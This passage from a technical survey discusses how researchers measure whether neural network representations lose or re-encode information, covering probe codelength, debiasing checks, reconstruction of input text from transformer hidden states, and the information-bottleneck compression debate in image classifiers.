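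For the harder format, the sum is 100 + 80 + 80 + 30 = 290 bits. With partial loss, the probe learns all it can from the first 100 labels, which take 100 bits, and each of the other 900 then takes 0.211 bits, so the total is also 100 + 190 = 290 bits. This would happen if the network stored the label plainly but got it wrong for one input in 30, which would leave 0.211 bits of uncertainty per label that no probe could remove.

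If codelength rises from 150 to 290 bits between two checkpoints, the network may have re-encoded the property in a harder format or erased part of it, and the end of the probe's learning curve distinguishes the two. If the network re-encoded the property, the probe gets back to a loss of 0.05, so the later representation still carries at least 0.95 bits about each label. If the network erased part of it, the loss stays at 0.211 however many labels the researcher adds.

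The last column gives the part of the codelength due to learning the probe, excluding the loss that remains at the end. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines this quantity as the online codelength minus n times the final model's loss on new examples. The table assumes that this loss equals the loss in the last block. The paper developed the measure for fine-tuning, to distinguish capabilities a model already has in latent form from ones it must be taught, but the calculation is the same for a probe.

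Voita and Titov make a similar split, but they subtract the final probe's cross-entropy on the data Alice sent rather than on new examples. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports reading their difference as the part of the code length that comes from learning the probe. It proves that the online code length minus the code length under the trained network is an upper bound on the description length of that network's weights.

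The two versions give different results when a probe memorises its training labels. In the bottom row, a large probe could memorise all 1,000 labels and reach a loss near zero on them. By Voita and Titov's measure, describing the probe would then take about 1,000 bits, and describing the labels would take almost none. By Donoway and colleagues' measure, the cost of learning is zero, because the probe has learned nothing that helps with new examples. Loss on new examples is the better choice for comparing checkpoints. A low cost of learning is still ambiguous on its own, since it occurs both when a property is very easy to read and when there is nothing to read.

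### Dependence on the size of the dataset

The tie at 290 bits depends on the number of labels. With the first 400 labels, the harder format takes 260 bits and partial loss of information takes 163, and the harder format has the higher final probe loss. With 10,000 labels and the same final probe losses as in the tie, the harder format takes 740 bits and partial loss of information takes about 2,190. So a small dataset can make an intact representation in a harder format look worse than one that has lost information.

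Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, raise this objection to codelength in general. In their theoretical example, each input is a string of d bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones at certain fixed positions is odd. One representation is the label with random errors. The other is the raw string, from which a learner can identify the positions exactly after seeing d suitably different examples. The codelength is shorter for the noisy label when there are far fewer than d examples and for the raw string when there are far more.

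This example also shows that a flat learning curve does not prove erasure. Until a learner has seen nearly d examples, it can rarely predict the next label, so its loss stays at about 1 bit per label and then drops suddenly. If d were 1,500, the total loss over 1,000 labels would be about 1,000 bits, as in the bottom row of the table, even though the string determines every label. Probes trained by gradient descent usually do even worse on long strings of this kind.

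Whitney and colleagues found the same reversal in ELMo on a part-of-speech task with 48 tags. The values are in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

| Labels | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Codelength | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 461 | Final loss per label | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 474,838 | Codelength | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| 474,838 | Final loss per label | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

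With 461 labels, layer 0 has the shortest codelength. With 474,838, it has by far the longest.

Their remedy is surplus description length. The researcher chooses a tolerance ε, a loss that counts as having solved the task, and adds up only the loss above it:

SDL = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε)

where L(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i examples. Once the probe reaches the tolerance, further labels add nothing, provided that more data never makes it worse. If the probe hasn't reached it by the end of the data, the sum is only a lower bound, and the researcher can report it as such. With a tolerance of 0.1 nats, ELMo's layer 1 has a surplus of 2,765 nats and layer 2 has 7,070, while layer 0 has at least 40,883 because its loss never came down to 0.1.

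In the example with 1,000 labels, a tolerance of 0.1 bits gives the harder format a surplus of 220 bits, which then stops growing. Partial loss gives a surplus of 190 bits after 1,000 labels, which grows by 11 bits with every 100 labels after that. When comparing two checkpoints, a sensible tolerance is the loss that the probe reached at the earlier one. If the probe reaches that loss again at the later checkpoint, the later representation carries at least as much information as the probe extracted before. If it doesn't, the researcher cannot tell whether the information is gone or the probe needed more labels.

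### Dependence on the probe and the prior

More data won't help if the probe cannot compute the property from the representation. In the two-bit example, logistic regression needs about 1,000 bits to encode 1,000 labels whether the network has re-encoded a or erased it. A different family of probes might reach a lower loss at the end of the learning curve. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on the probe in the same way, and suggest combining several learning algorithms.

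The variational code also depends on the prior. If the prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, encoding a weight of 1 to within about 0.1 takes 3.3 bits. If the activations shrink tenfold, the probe needs a weight of 10, to within about 1, to make the same predictions, and encoding it takes 72 bits. The codelength rises even though only the scale of the activations has changed, much as a fixed penalty on weights can lower a probe's accuracy. Standardising the activations reduces this effect, as does using a prior that gives more probability to large weights.

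The online code has no explicit prior, but the choice of starting weights and optimiser has a similar effect. Voita and Titov's two codes usually agree, but they ranked two models differently on coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. At ELMo's layer 2, the variational codelength was 56.8 kbits for the trained model and 54.3 kbits for one with random weights above the word vectors, while the online codelength was 55 kbits for the trained model and 65 kbits for the random one. A small rise in one codelength between two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence even of a change in format.

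### Codelength across checkpoints

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues made the most extensive use of codelength over training. They studied BERT over 2 million training steps, using linear probes with the variational code, and expressed each codelength as a percentage of the untrained network's.

Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and more slowly afterwards. For parts of speech, the score had nearly settled by about step 10,000, but the codelength kept falling. For coreference, question answering and inference between sentences, scores improved little while codelengths continued to shrink. These properties were becoming easier for a probe to read at a nearly constant score, whereas in the example the format became harder to read. The study did not find a general decline in scores, so it doesn't test whether codelength can explain one.

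Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also tracked where in the representation space the probes found each property. A linear probe's weight matrix has one column per class, and these columns span a subspace. To compare two probes, the researchers compute perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace and put them in matrices Q_A and Q_B. The singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces. An angle of 0° means the probes share a direction, and 90° means they have none in common.

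The subspaces kept rotating after the scores had stabilized. The subspaces of networks with different starting weights were more than 80° apart at the same training step, although the scores varied little and each task relied on layers of similar depth. The subspaces of two networks with the same starting weights but slightly different training data were about 60° apart. So a property can be encoded in almost unrelated directions in different networks, and probes can still read it about equally well.

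A large angle between probes trained at successive checkpoints, with a steady codelength, suggests that the model has re-encoded the property in different coordinates rather than lost it. This evidence is not conclusive, because two probes trained on the same checkpoint can also differ by a large angle if several directions carry the property. The probes are also linear, so neither measure can track a property once its encoding becomes nonlinear.

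Codelength increased during training in *An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects* (Gjinika, Arici et al., 2024). The researchers measured it using the online code with nonlinear probes on checkpoints of three Pythia models (70, 160 and 410 million parameters). In four tasks, the probes classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, with a different kind of error or mixture of errors in each task. In a fifth, they classified sentences as humorous or not. The researchers report compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe divided by the codelength, so higher values are better.

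In the last layer of the two smaller models, compression dropped markedly after about 150 to 180 billion tokens of training, on every task except the mixture of errors, where it had always been low. It did not drop in the last layer of the largest model. Gjinika and colleagues suggest that the last layer specialises in its training task and "forgets" linguistic information, but they call for more analysis. (They describe the task as predicting masked words, whereas Pythia learns to predict the next token.)

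Their compression values cannot confirm this, because a fall in compression is a rise in total codelength, but one result favors a harder format, at least in part. At the final checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy on one of the grammar tasks was very high at every layer and averaged 97.55%, while compression ranged from 2.1 to 10. At a compression of 2.1, each label takes 0.48 bits to encode. It would take only 0.17 bits with a probe that is right 97.55% of the time and equally confident in every answer. Most of the codelength at the worst layer therefore came from slow learning or misplaced confidence, not from labels that the final probe could not predict.

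The same calculation weakens another inference by Gjinika and colleagues. After 512 training steps, the last layer of this model gave 95.25% accuracy on the same task but a compression of only 3.77, and they take the low compression as a sign that the representation does not fully contain the property. But the two figures describe about the same level of performance, because a compression of 3.77 corresponds to 0.27 bits per label, and a probe with 95.25% accuracy and equal confidence in every prediction would need 0.28 bits.

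Dataset size also affects compression. The task with the second-lowest compression had 2,000 sentences instead of 4,000, and the researchers suspect that this explains its lower values. With 4,000 sentences and a first block of 0.1%, Alice and Bob train their first probe on only four examples.

### Codelength as a check on removed attributes

Researchers trying to remove an attribute such as gender from a representation want the codelength to be long. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) added a small network, the scrubber, on top of BERT. They trained the two against an adversary, as Elazar and Goldberg had done, then fitted new probes and reported their F1 score (random guessing gives 50) and online codelength.

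| Attribute and text | Representation | F1 | Codelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, tweets | BERT before fine-tuning | 74.3 | 242.6 |
| Race, tweets | Fine-tuned, no adversary | 81.7 | 176.2 |
| Race, tweets | Scrubbed | 58.2 | 290.6 |
| Gender, biographies | BERT before fine-tuning | 99.2 | 27.6 |
| Gender, biographies | Fine-tuned, no adversary | 62.3 | 448.9 |
| Gender, biographies | Scrubbed | 57.1 | 449.5 |

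The scrubber clearly made race harder to read, but for gender in the biographies, ordinary fine-tuning had already produced nearly all of the increase in codelength. In both cases the probe still beat random guessing on the scrubbed vectors, so some information about the attribute remained.

If these codelengths are in thousands of bits, as Voita and Titov's are, most of them are too long to be taken literally. The tweet dataset has 166,000 training labels with two possible values, so Alice could send them all in 166,000 bits without a probe. All three codelengths for race are longer than that, even the one for a probe with an F1 of 81.7. A probe that overfits small blocks and makes confident mistakes on the next block can produce such values. Once a codelength exceeds the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe, any further increase reflects a worse probe and is not additional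 evidence of removal. Alice and Bob could prevent this by agreeing to ignore the probe whenever it does worse than guessing.

Codelength has been more useful for showing that removal failed. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from their biographies. They measured bias as the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and how much more often the model correctly classified women than men in it. Leaving out training examples to balance the data reduced this correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but the compression of gender fell only from 4.12 to 3.57. When they retrained just the final classification layer, the correlation returned to 0.70. As the compression suggested, the representation had kept information about gender that a new classifier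 could use.

Low compression did not guarantee unbiased output, though. When Orgad and colleagues instead deleted names and gendered words from the training texts, compression dropped to 1.70, the lowest value in the experiment, but the correlation was still 0.70.

Some methods intended to reduce a model's reliance on an unwanted feature make it easier for a probe to learn to extract that feature. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports this for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another and tend to rely on shortcuts such as shared words. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports the same result on three datasets for every debiasing method it tested except its own. A model may need to represent a shortcut clearly to correct for it, so its output can become less biased while the bias becomes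 easier to extract from its internal representations.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, also found that debiasing sometimes raised the compression of gender while reducing bias in the output. Their layer-by-layer results include a case where a long codelength cannot mean erasure. In BERT, RoBERTa and a newer text-embedding model, the compression of gender fell through the network and, near the final layers, was lower than in an untrained network of the same design. It then rose to its highest value in the last layer. They describe the models as suppressing gender and then reconstructing it. By the data-processing inequality, however, the layers with low compression must still have contained information about gender, either in a format that was hard for the probe to learn or at token positions it did not read.

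## Can the input be reconstructed from the later representation?

A probe tests for one property at a time, but if someone can rebuild a network's input from a representation, the representation still contains information about every property that depends only on the input, including ones nobody has thought to probe for.

Suppose a decoder g rebuilds the text S from the representation R, so that g(R) = S, and a property T is a function t of the text. Then T = t(g(R)), so T can be computed from R. For example, if a decoder can rebuild the word "walked" from a representation in a late checkpoint of Pythia, we can look up its lexeme, "walk", in a dictionary, even if a linear probe predicts the lexeme poorly. When the text doesn't fully determine the property, as with a reader's opinion of a review, R still carries as much information about it as the text does.

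Even imperfect reconstruction can show that the representation retains a property. If a decoder gets the whole text right for 97% of inputs, any property computed from its output is right for at least 97% of them. But failed reconstruction doesn't show that the property was erased. If a vector stored only a text's topic, the text couldn't be rebuilt from it, yet a probe could read the topic without error.

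Researchers have reconstructed inputs by trying candidate tokens, by adjusting an input until its representation matches the target, and by training a decoder on pairs of representations and texts. The first two methods require the network's weights because they involve running it, but training a decoder requires only the pairs.

### Trying one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues turned their injectivity theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT (Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative Updates). It relies on the fact that in a decoder-only model, the state (the vector at each position) depends only on the tokens up to that position.

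Imagine a model with a vocabulary of three tokens, which it encodes as "dog" = (1, 0), "cat" = (0, 1) and "ran" = (1, 1). Its state at each position is the token's code plus half the previous state. The text "cat ran" then produces the states (0, 1) and (1, 1.5). Someone who has these two states and the model, but not the text, can proceed as follows:

1. At position 1, "dog" gives (1, 0), which doesn't match (0, 1). "Cat" gives (0, 1), which does, so the first token is "cat".
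2. At position 2, the candidates follow "cat". "Dog" gives (1, 0.5) and "cat" gives (0, 1.5), and neither matches (1, 1.5). "Ran" gives (1, 1.5), so the second token is "ran".

This took five trials, and the maximum was six, three for each position. For 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, the maximum is about a million trials, whereas there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token texts. SIPIT usually needs far fewer trials than the maximum because it uses the network's gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

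Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on GPT-2 Small with 100 texts of 20 tokens, about a tenth of them random strings. It recovered every token, averaging 28 seconds per text. Trying tokens in random order also recovered everything but took about 3,890 seconds. An older gradient method for finding prompts ran for over 6,000 seconds and recovered nothing. SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token texts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

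The algorithm needs the model's weights and the states at every position of one layer. In exact arithmetic, the state at the last position is enough to identify the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state alone to future work. Without the earlier states, a search can't confirm each token before guessing the next, so it has to test whole texts.

### What a successful search proves

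If a layer had lost the difference between "walked" and "talked" after the same opening words, both words would produce a state that matches the observed one. If only one does, the layer has kept the difference, at least at the precision of the stored numbers.

SIPIT's success doesn't show that the difference is easy to read. The algorithm runs each guessed word through the network and checks whether it produces the same state, so it never has to work out how the state encodes the word. Someone with a public encryption key can similarly check a guess at a secret message by encrypting the guess. SIPIT's check works equally well however badly the layer has scrambled its contents, and the theorem implies that it would work on a network with random weights. If a researcher ran SIPIT before and after a fall in probe accuracy, it could recover all the text both times. That would rule out erasure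 in the layer as a whole, but it wouldn't show how the format had changed.

A successful search also doesn't prove that the information is at the position the probe reads. Suppose every text consists of two random bits, b and then a, and the state at the second position stores only a XOR b. On its own, that state carries no information about a, so no probe that reads only the second position could recover it. SIPIT can recover a because it has already identified b from the first position.

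### Adjusting an input until it matches

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, treat the unknown token as a continuous vector. At each position, they start from an arbitrary embedding, run it through GPT-2 Small, and adjust it step by step to reduce the squared difference between its last-layer state and the target state. They then look up the real tokens nearest to the adjusted embedding, run each through the model, and keep the first that reproduces the target.

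The results depended heavily on how long the search ran. With 2,000 candidate tokens per position, the search recovered 14% of ten-token web texts exactly after 250 steps of adjustment and 84% after 2,000 steps. With 10,000 candidates and 2,000 steps, it recovered 97.5%. The states were equally informative in all three cases, so a researcher who stopped at 250 steps might have concluded that most of the texts were unrecoverable.

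Słowikowski and Majewski credit the wider choice of candidates for the improvement from 66.9% in their standard setting to 97.5%. But they also doubled the number of steps, and the intermediate figure of 84% suggests that the extra steps contributed about half of the gain. Most of the remaining errors were common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. SIPIT, which tests a real token after every adjustment, made no errors on the same kind of text and took 0.65 seconds per token instead of 18 to 31.

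The method can check its own output by running each token it chooses through the model and comparing the resulting state with the target. For correctly recovered texts, the accumulated squared error stayed near 10⁻¹¹. After a wrong token, the error jumped, and by the end of the text it was about ten orders of magnitude larger.

This check can distinguish a failed search from lost information. If the proposed text is wrong and does not reproduce the target states, the search has missed the true text, which does reproduce them. If a wrong text reproduced the target states exactly, the information that distinguished it from the true text would be gone from that layer. The errors that Słowikowski and Majewski describe are failed searches.

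### Training a decoder

A trained decoder has to learn how the representation encodes the text, so its score depends on the representation's format as well as the information it contains. Training the decoder requires no labels because any text run through the network can serve as an example. Researchers can therefore train it on far more data than a probe.

Badger trained decoders of this kind within a fixed computing budget, and they recovered about 5% of a 512-token text from the last vector of a small trained transformer. A learned linear map spreads this vector into one input per token, and a network, usually of the same size and design as the frozen model, predicts all the tokens. Badger also tried larger, publicly available models and shorter texts:

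| Frozen model and text | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large, web text | 40.2% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama (1 billion parameters), web text | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters), web text | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| BERT large, mathematical text | 72.3% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 9.6% |

The last row shows that the score also depends on the text. Mathematical writing is less varied, so the decoder may have predicted more of it from learned patterns in such writing.

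Badger concludes that trained language models retain little of their input in this vector. Bell gives a reason for caution, because the amount recovered also depended on how much data the decoder was trained on. Bell trained a 57-million-parameter decoder to rebuild 32-token texts from the middle layer of GPT-2 Small. From the last token's state alone, it recovered 5.5% of tokens after training on 100,000 examples and 7.8% after training on 500,000, with the network unchanged. It never recovered a whole text. The decoder that rebuilt 94% of texts exactly used the states at all 32 positions.

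A search can sometimes identify the input from a single state even when a decoder can't reconstruct it. Bell added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 to every entry of GPT-2's last state. The best decoder then recovered 2.2% of the tokens, but the best search through 50,000 candidate texts found the right one 99.4% of the time. The search had an easier task, because picking one text out of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, while specifying 32 arbitrary tokens takes about 500. Its success proves that the noisy state still carried nearly all of those 16 bits, but leaves open whether the state also carried the rest of the information needed to reconstruct the text.

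### The noise level at which recovery breaks

A search picks the candidate input whose state is nearest to the observed one. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and only one other candidate, whose state is a distance m from the true one, the search makes mistakes at the same rate as the best decoder for two noisy classes, described earlier. That rate rises from 0.6% when σ is m/5 to 16% when σ is m/2, so recovery fails quite suddenly around that point.

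Recovery fails more easily when there are more rival tokens, because any one of them might end up nearest. The error rate for one rival is at most e^(−m²/8σ²), where m is the gap, and summing this over GPT-2's 50,256 wrong tokens gives an upper limit on the total error. Bell calculates that the gap must be at least 10.25σ to keep this limit below 10% per token. Smaller gaps are often enough in practice, because most rivals are much further away than the nearest one.

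In Mistral-7B, the typical gap to the nearest rival was 5.13, and Bell estimated that a search among 500 candidates would succeed half the time at a σ of about 1.5. The measured success rate was 93.6% at σ = 1 and 19.2% at σ = 2. The model's predictions failed at a much lower σ, about 0.2. Between these levels, a search can still identify the text even though the model's remaining layers no longer predict the next word properly.

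The effect of noise on the search depends on the size of the noise relative to the gap. At σ = 5, the search found the right text 99.4% of the time in GPT-2 Small, where the typical gap was about 47, but only 0.3% of the time in Mistral-7B.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT works under a stricter condition, that the total length of the error is less than half the smallest gap between candidate states. In the three-token example, the smallest gap after "cat" is 1, so any error shorter than 0.5 is harmless. Noise with σ = 5 in all 768 entries of a GPT-2 state has a length of about 139, far more than half the gap of 47. The search still worked because only the part of the noise that points towards another candidate state can cause a mistake. The guarantee has to cover the worst case, in which all the error points that way.

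A researcher could use these thresholds to compare two checkpoints. They would add noise to the states, scaled to the typical activation size at each checkpoint, and find the level at which the search begins to fail. To test a single property, the candidates should differ in that property and as little else as possible, such as "walked" and "talked" for the lexeme. Gaps between whole texts are less informative because they can stay the same size while a single distinction fades. Von Strauss found in finished models that as texts get longer, the closest pairs move closer together relative to the number of tokens in which they differ, so both checkpoints should receive texts of the same length.

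### Controls for a failed reconstruction

When reconstruction fails at a later checkpoint, the decoder may be too weak, the search may have missed the original input, or the information may be gone. The researcher can check for a failed search by running the proposed text through the network and comparing the resulting representation with the target. The same check works for a trained decoder's output if the researcher has the network's weights. To find out whether the decoder is too weak, the researcher has to try it on other networks.

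The earlier checkpoint is an obvious control for a decoder trained on the later one. The researcher trains a new decoder on the earlier checkpoint with the same design, texts and number of steps, because a decoder carried over from one checkpoint to the other could fail even if the representation had only been rotated. If both decoders fail, the method was too weak to detect a change. If the earlier one succeeds, this decoder design can reconstruct the input from at least one format.

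Badger reports a case of this kind in a masked mixer, an architecture that replaces attention with learned mixing of positions. After the mixer was trained to reproduce its input, a decoder recovered 77.0% of the tokens in a 512-token text from the mixer's vector. After further training for retrieval, which teaches a model to match related texts, the same procedure recovered 5.5%. The first result shows that such a vector can hold most of the text in a form the decoder can learn to read. Retrieval training may have erased the information, or re-encoded it in a format the decoder could not learn within its training budget. The injectivity theorem doesn't settle which happened, because it covers transformers and not mixers.

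Models trained to reproduce their input also show how much a newly trained decoder misses. A transformer trained on this task together with its decoder got 43.3% of the tokens right, compared with 33.5% for a new decoder trained on a frozen model. Badger does not regard this as a substantial underestimate, but the new decoder recovered nearly a quarter fewer tokens than the original one, so a drop of that size between two checkpoints would be weak evidence of erasure.

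An untrained network is the other useful control. If it is a transformer with smooth activations, its last state is different for every text in exact arithmetic, so a decoder can't fail on it because two texts share a state. Badger's decoders did almost as badly on an untrained transformer as on a trained one, so the trained model's low score isn't evidence that training removed anything. They scored 4.67% on both the untrained transformer and an untrained mixer, which would be expected if they had learned little more than to guess the most common token.

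A decoder given blank or shuffled states would measure this kind of guessing directly, but Bell did not run one. When noise was concentrated in the entries that matter least to the model's predictions, the decoder that saw all 32 positions recovered 1.1% of tokens. Bell acknowledges that without the blank or shuffled baseline, nobody can tell whether the 1.1% came from the states or from the decoder's knowledge of English.

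## Do image classifiers discard distinctions their task does not need?

The injectivity theorem does not cover many image classifiers, so they may map different images to the same vector. A network that only has to tell vehicles from animals could give cars and ships identical representations and still classify every image correctly. Researchers have disagreed since 2017 about whether training causes networks to discard such distinctions. They first argued over estimates of the total information that representations carry about the input. Later experiments tracked individual distinctions, and two of them, on nearly the same network, led to opposite conclusions.

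### The compression phase

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks to sort patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes. There are only 4,096 such patterns, so they could run all of them through a network at any point in training. The units used tanh activations, whose values lie between −1 and 1. To estimate how much information a layer carried about its input, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's activation fell into.

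For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the class. Over the next thousands of epochs, their estimated information about the input fell. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this decline the compression phase and attributed it to the random fluctuations of stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training on small random batches. They believed that compression largely explains why networks do not overfit.

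In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first published in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the decline with tanh, but in ReLU layers the estimate only rose. They found the same contrast with a different estimator in larger networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Training on all the examples at once, which removes the random fluctuations, produced about as much compression as training on small batches. Some networks that did not compress still performed well on new data.

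Their simplest model has a single unit that computes tanh(wx) for an input x drawn from a standard Gaussian. At w = 0.01, nearly all outputs fall into the two bins next to zero, and the binned estimate is about 1 bit. At w = 1, the outputs spread over all 30 bins, and the estimate is 4.9 bits. At w = 100, most outputs lie close to −1 or 1, and the estimate drops to 1.2 bits. Yet in exact arithmetic, anyone who knows w can compute x from the output at all three weights. A tanh network that starts with small weights and ends with large ones will therefore seem to gain information and then lose it.

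### Why binned estimates fall when points move together

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the binned estimate falls during training because the 4,096 patterns come to occupy fewer bins. With a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, almost every choice of weights gives the patterns distinct representations, so the true mutual information is 12 bits at every epoch. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the estimated curves approached this constant.

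They illustrate the mechanism with one unit that adds noise to its output. It receives −3, −1, 1 or 3, equally often, and has to separate 3 from the rest. After training, it computes roughly tanh(w(x − 2.3)), with a weight w that keeps growing. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, three illustrative weights give these results:

| w | Outputs for −3, −1, 1 and 3, before noise | Information about the input, with noise |
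|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.49, −0.32, −0.13, 0.07 | about 2 bits |
| 1 | −1.00, −1.00, −0.86, 0.60 | about 1.5 bits |
| 3 | −1.00, −1.00, −1.00, 0.97 | about 0.8 bits |

The outputs for the three inputs of the same class move closer together until the noise hides the differences between them. Without noise, the unit carries 2 bits at every weight. Bins have a similar effect to noise, because nearby points usually share a bin. The compression phase is therefore erasure at the resolution the researchers set when they chose the bins.

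Goldfeld and colleagues confirmed this in a version of the original network with a little noise in every hidden unit. Information rose while the representations spread out, and it fell as inputs of the same class clustered. When they trained the network with a penalty that discourages this clustering, the compression disappeared, and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. They also observed compression in a purely linear network, so tanh saturation is not the only possible cause.

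Larger networks may show no compression even when their activations are measured coarsely. For a network trained on MNIST, Goldfeld and colleagues recorded only whether each unit's activation was positive, and nearly every one of 10,000 images still had its own pattern in every layer throughout training.

Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed the literature and concluded that the compression it reports is often geometric and need not involve losing information. Results still depend on the estimator. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that dynamics in ResNets, a common family of image networks, are no longer interpretable when a kernel density estimate replaces binning. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) avoids the choice of resolution by studying networks with discrete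 activations, where mutual information is finite without bins or added noise. It concludes that compression does not necessarily indicate better performance on new data.

Some of the loss from layer to layer comes from a network's design, not its training. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, used linear decoders to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from that layer's output in nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Excluding layers that process one position at a time, the decoders explained nearly all the variance at the first layer and 10% to 40% at the last in seven of the networks. They recovered more from layers with random weights than from trained layers in some architectures, and less in others. How much a layer has to compress its input predicted recovery more consistently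 than depth did.

Measuring total information about the input also doesn't show which distinctions a network drops. Saxe and colleagues ran a simulation in which only part of the input mattered for the task. The network's total information about the input rose, but its information about the irrelevant part fell while it was learning the task, not in a later phase.

### Ten classes in two groups

Kleinman and colleagues trained a realistic network, the 18-layer ResNet-18, to report only whether a CIFAR-10 photograph belonged to an even-numbered or odd-numbered class. CIFAR-10 numbers its ten classes from 0 to 9. The even classes are airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships, and the odd classes are automobiles, cats, dogs, horses and trucks. The task did not require identifying the exact class, and a decoder lost the ability to do so around epoch 100.

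A photograph's class carries 3.32 bits of information, 1 of which comes from its group. At each epoch, Kleinman and colleagues trained a decoder with hidden layers of 200 and 100 units to extract class information from the network's 512-entry last layer. The amount it extracted rose above 1 bit early in training, although the network had never received the ten class labels, and later fell back to the 1 bit that the group provides.

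The late fall occurred only under some training conditions. It appeared with batches of 64 or 128 images but not with 256 or more. It also appeared with initial learning rates (the size of each training step) of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1, while at 0.01 and 0.001 the information rose and stayed high. Another architecture, All-CNN, showed a clear fall that stopped a little short of the minimum. Kleinman and colleagues conclude that stochastic gradient descent with small batches and large steps tends to produce representations that keep only what the task requires.

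CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups such as aquatic mammals, was an exception. A ResNet-18 trained to predict the group ended with little information about the class beyond its group, but the amount of this information that the decoder could recover did not visibly rise and then fall during training. Kleinman and colleagues suggest that the training settings may have been unsuitable, that classes in the same group may be too similar for the network to learn much about their differences, or that 500 images per class may be too few.

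They then trained a network on the 100 classes for 20 epochs before switching to the groups. This made probe accuracy rise and then fall, and it raised final accuracy from 83.5% to 85.6%. They take this as support for the idea that acquiring and then losing information helps a network learn. But the pretrained network also received extra labels, which alone could have improved its accuracy.

The same paper includes a simpler task, adapted from neuroscience. The network's input is a board of red and green squares and two targets, one red and one green, whose positions vary at random. It has to report only whether the target that matches the board's main colour is on the left or the right. The answer is the XOR of two bits, the board's main colour and the arrangement of the targets. Once the network has computed the answer, it no longer needs the colour.

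In a network with layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units, the decoder found 1 bit about the direction in the last layer at the end of training and almost nothing about the colour. The evidence for a real loss is better here than for the photographs, because the last layer's three activations can be plotted. Points for red and green boards overlapped, while points for left and right were separate. With 10 or 20 colours and a larger network, the last layer carried almost no readable colour information at any epoch, so there was almost none to lose during training.

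The starting weights also affected how much colour information the network retained. When Kleinman and colleagues first trained it to report the colour, some of this information remained after 80 further epochs on the direction task. Longer pretraining on colour left more of it and made the network less accurate on new boards, the opposite of the effect in CIFAR-100.

### Neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern called neural collapse, which would explain why a classifier loses such distinctions. If training continues after a network classifies every training image correctly, the last-layer vectors of images with the same label move closer to their mean. The means for the different labels move towards a symmetric arrangement in which they are all equally far apart.

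Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, measure how tightly the vectors cluster with

NC₁ = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here C is the number of labels, Σ_W describes the spread of vectors around their own label's mean, and Σ_B describes the spread of the means. † denotes a form of matrix inverse that also works when the means span only a few directions, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. NC₁ is a ratio of the spread within labels to the spread between them, and it approaches zero during collapse. At exactly zero, all images with the same label would share one vector, and the layer would retain nothing but the label. If the ratio is small but nonzero, the vectors can still carry finer distinctions.

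Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, connect this to the compression phase. They divide all vectors by the length of the longest one and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry. The information about the input that remains beyond the label is then at most

v / (2σ²) nats

where v is the average squared distance between a vector and its label's mean. Suppose the typical distance is 1% of the longest vector, so that v = 0.0001. At σ = 0.1 the limit is 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits, and every finer distinction is practically gone. At σ = 0.001 the limit is 50 nats, which leaves ample room for the ten classes.

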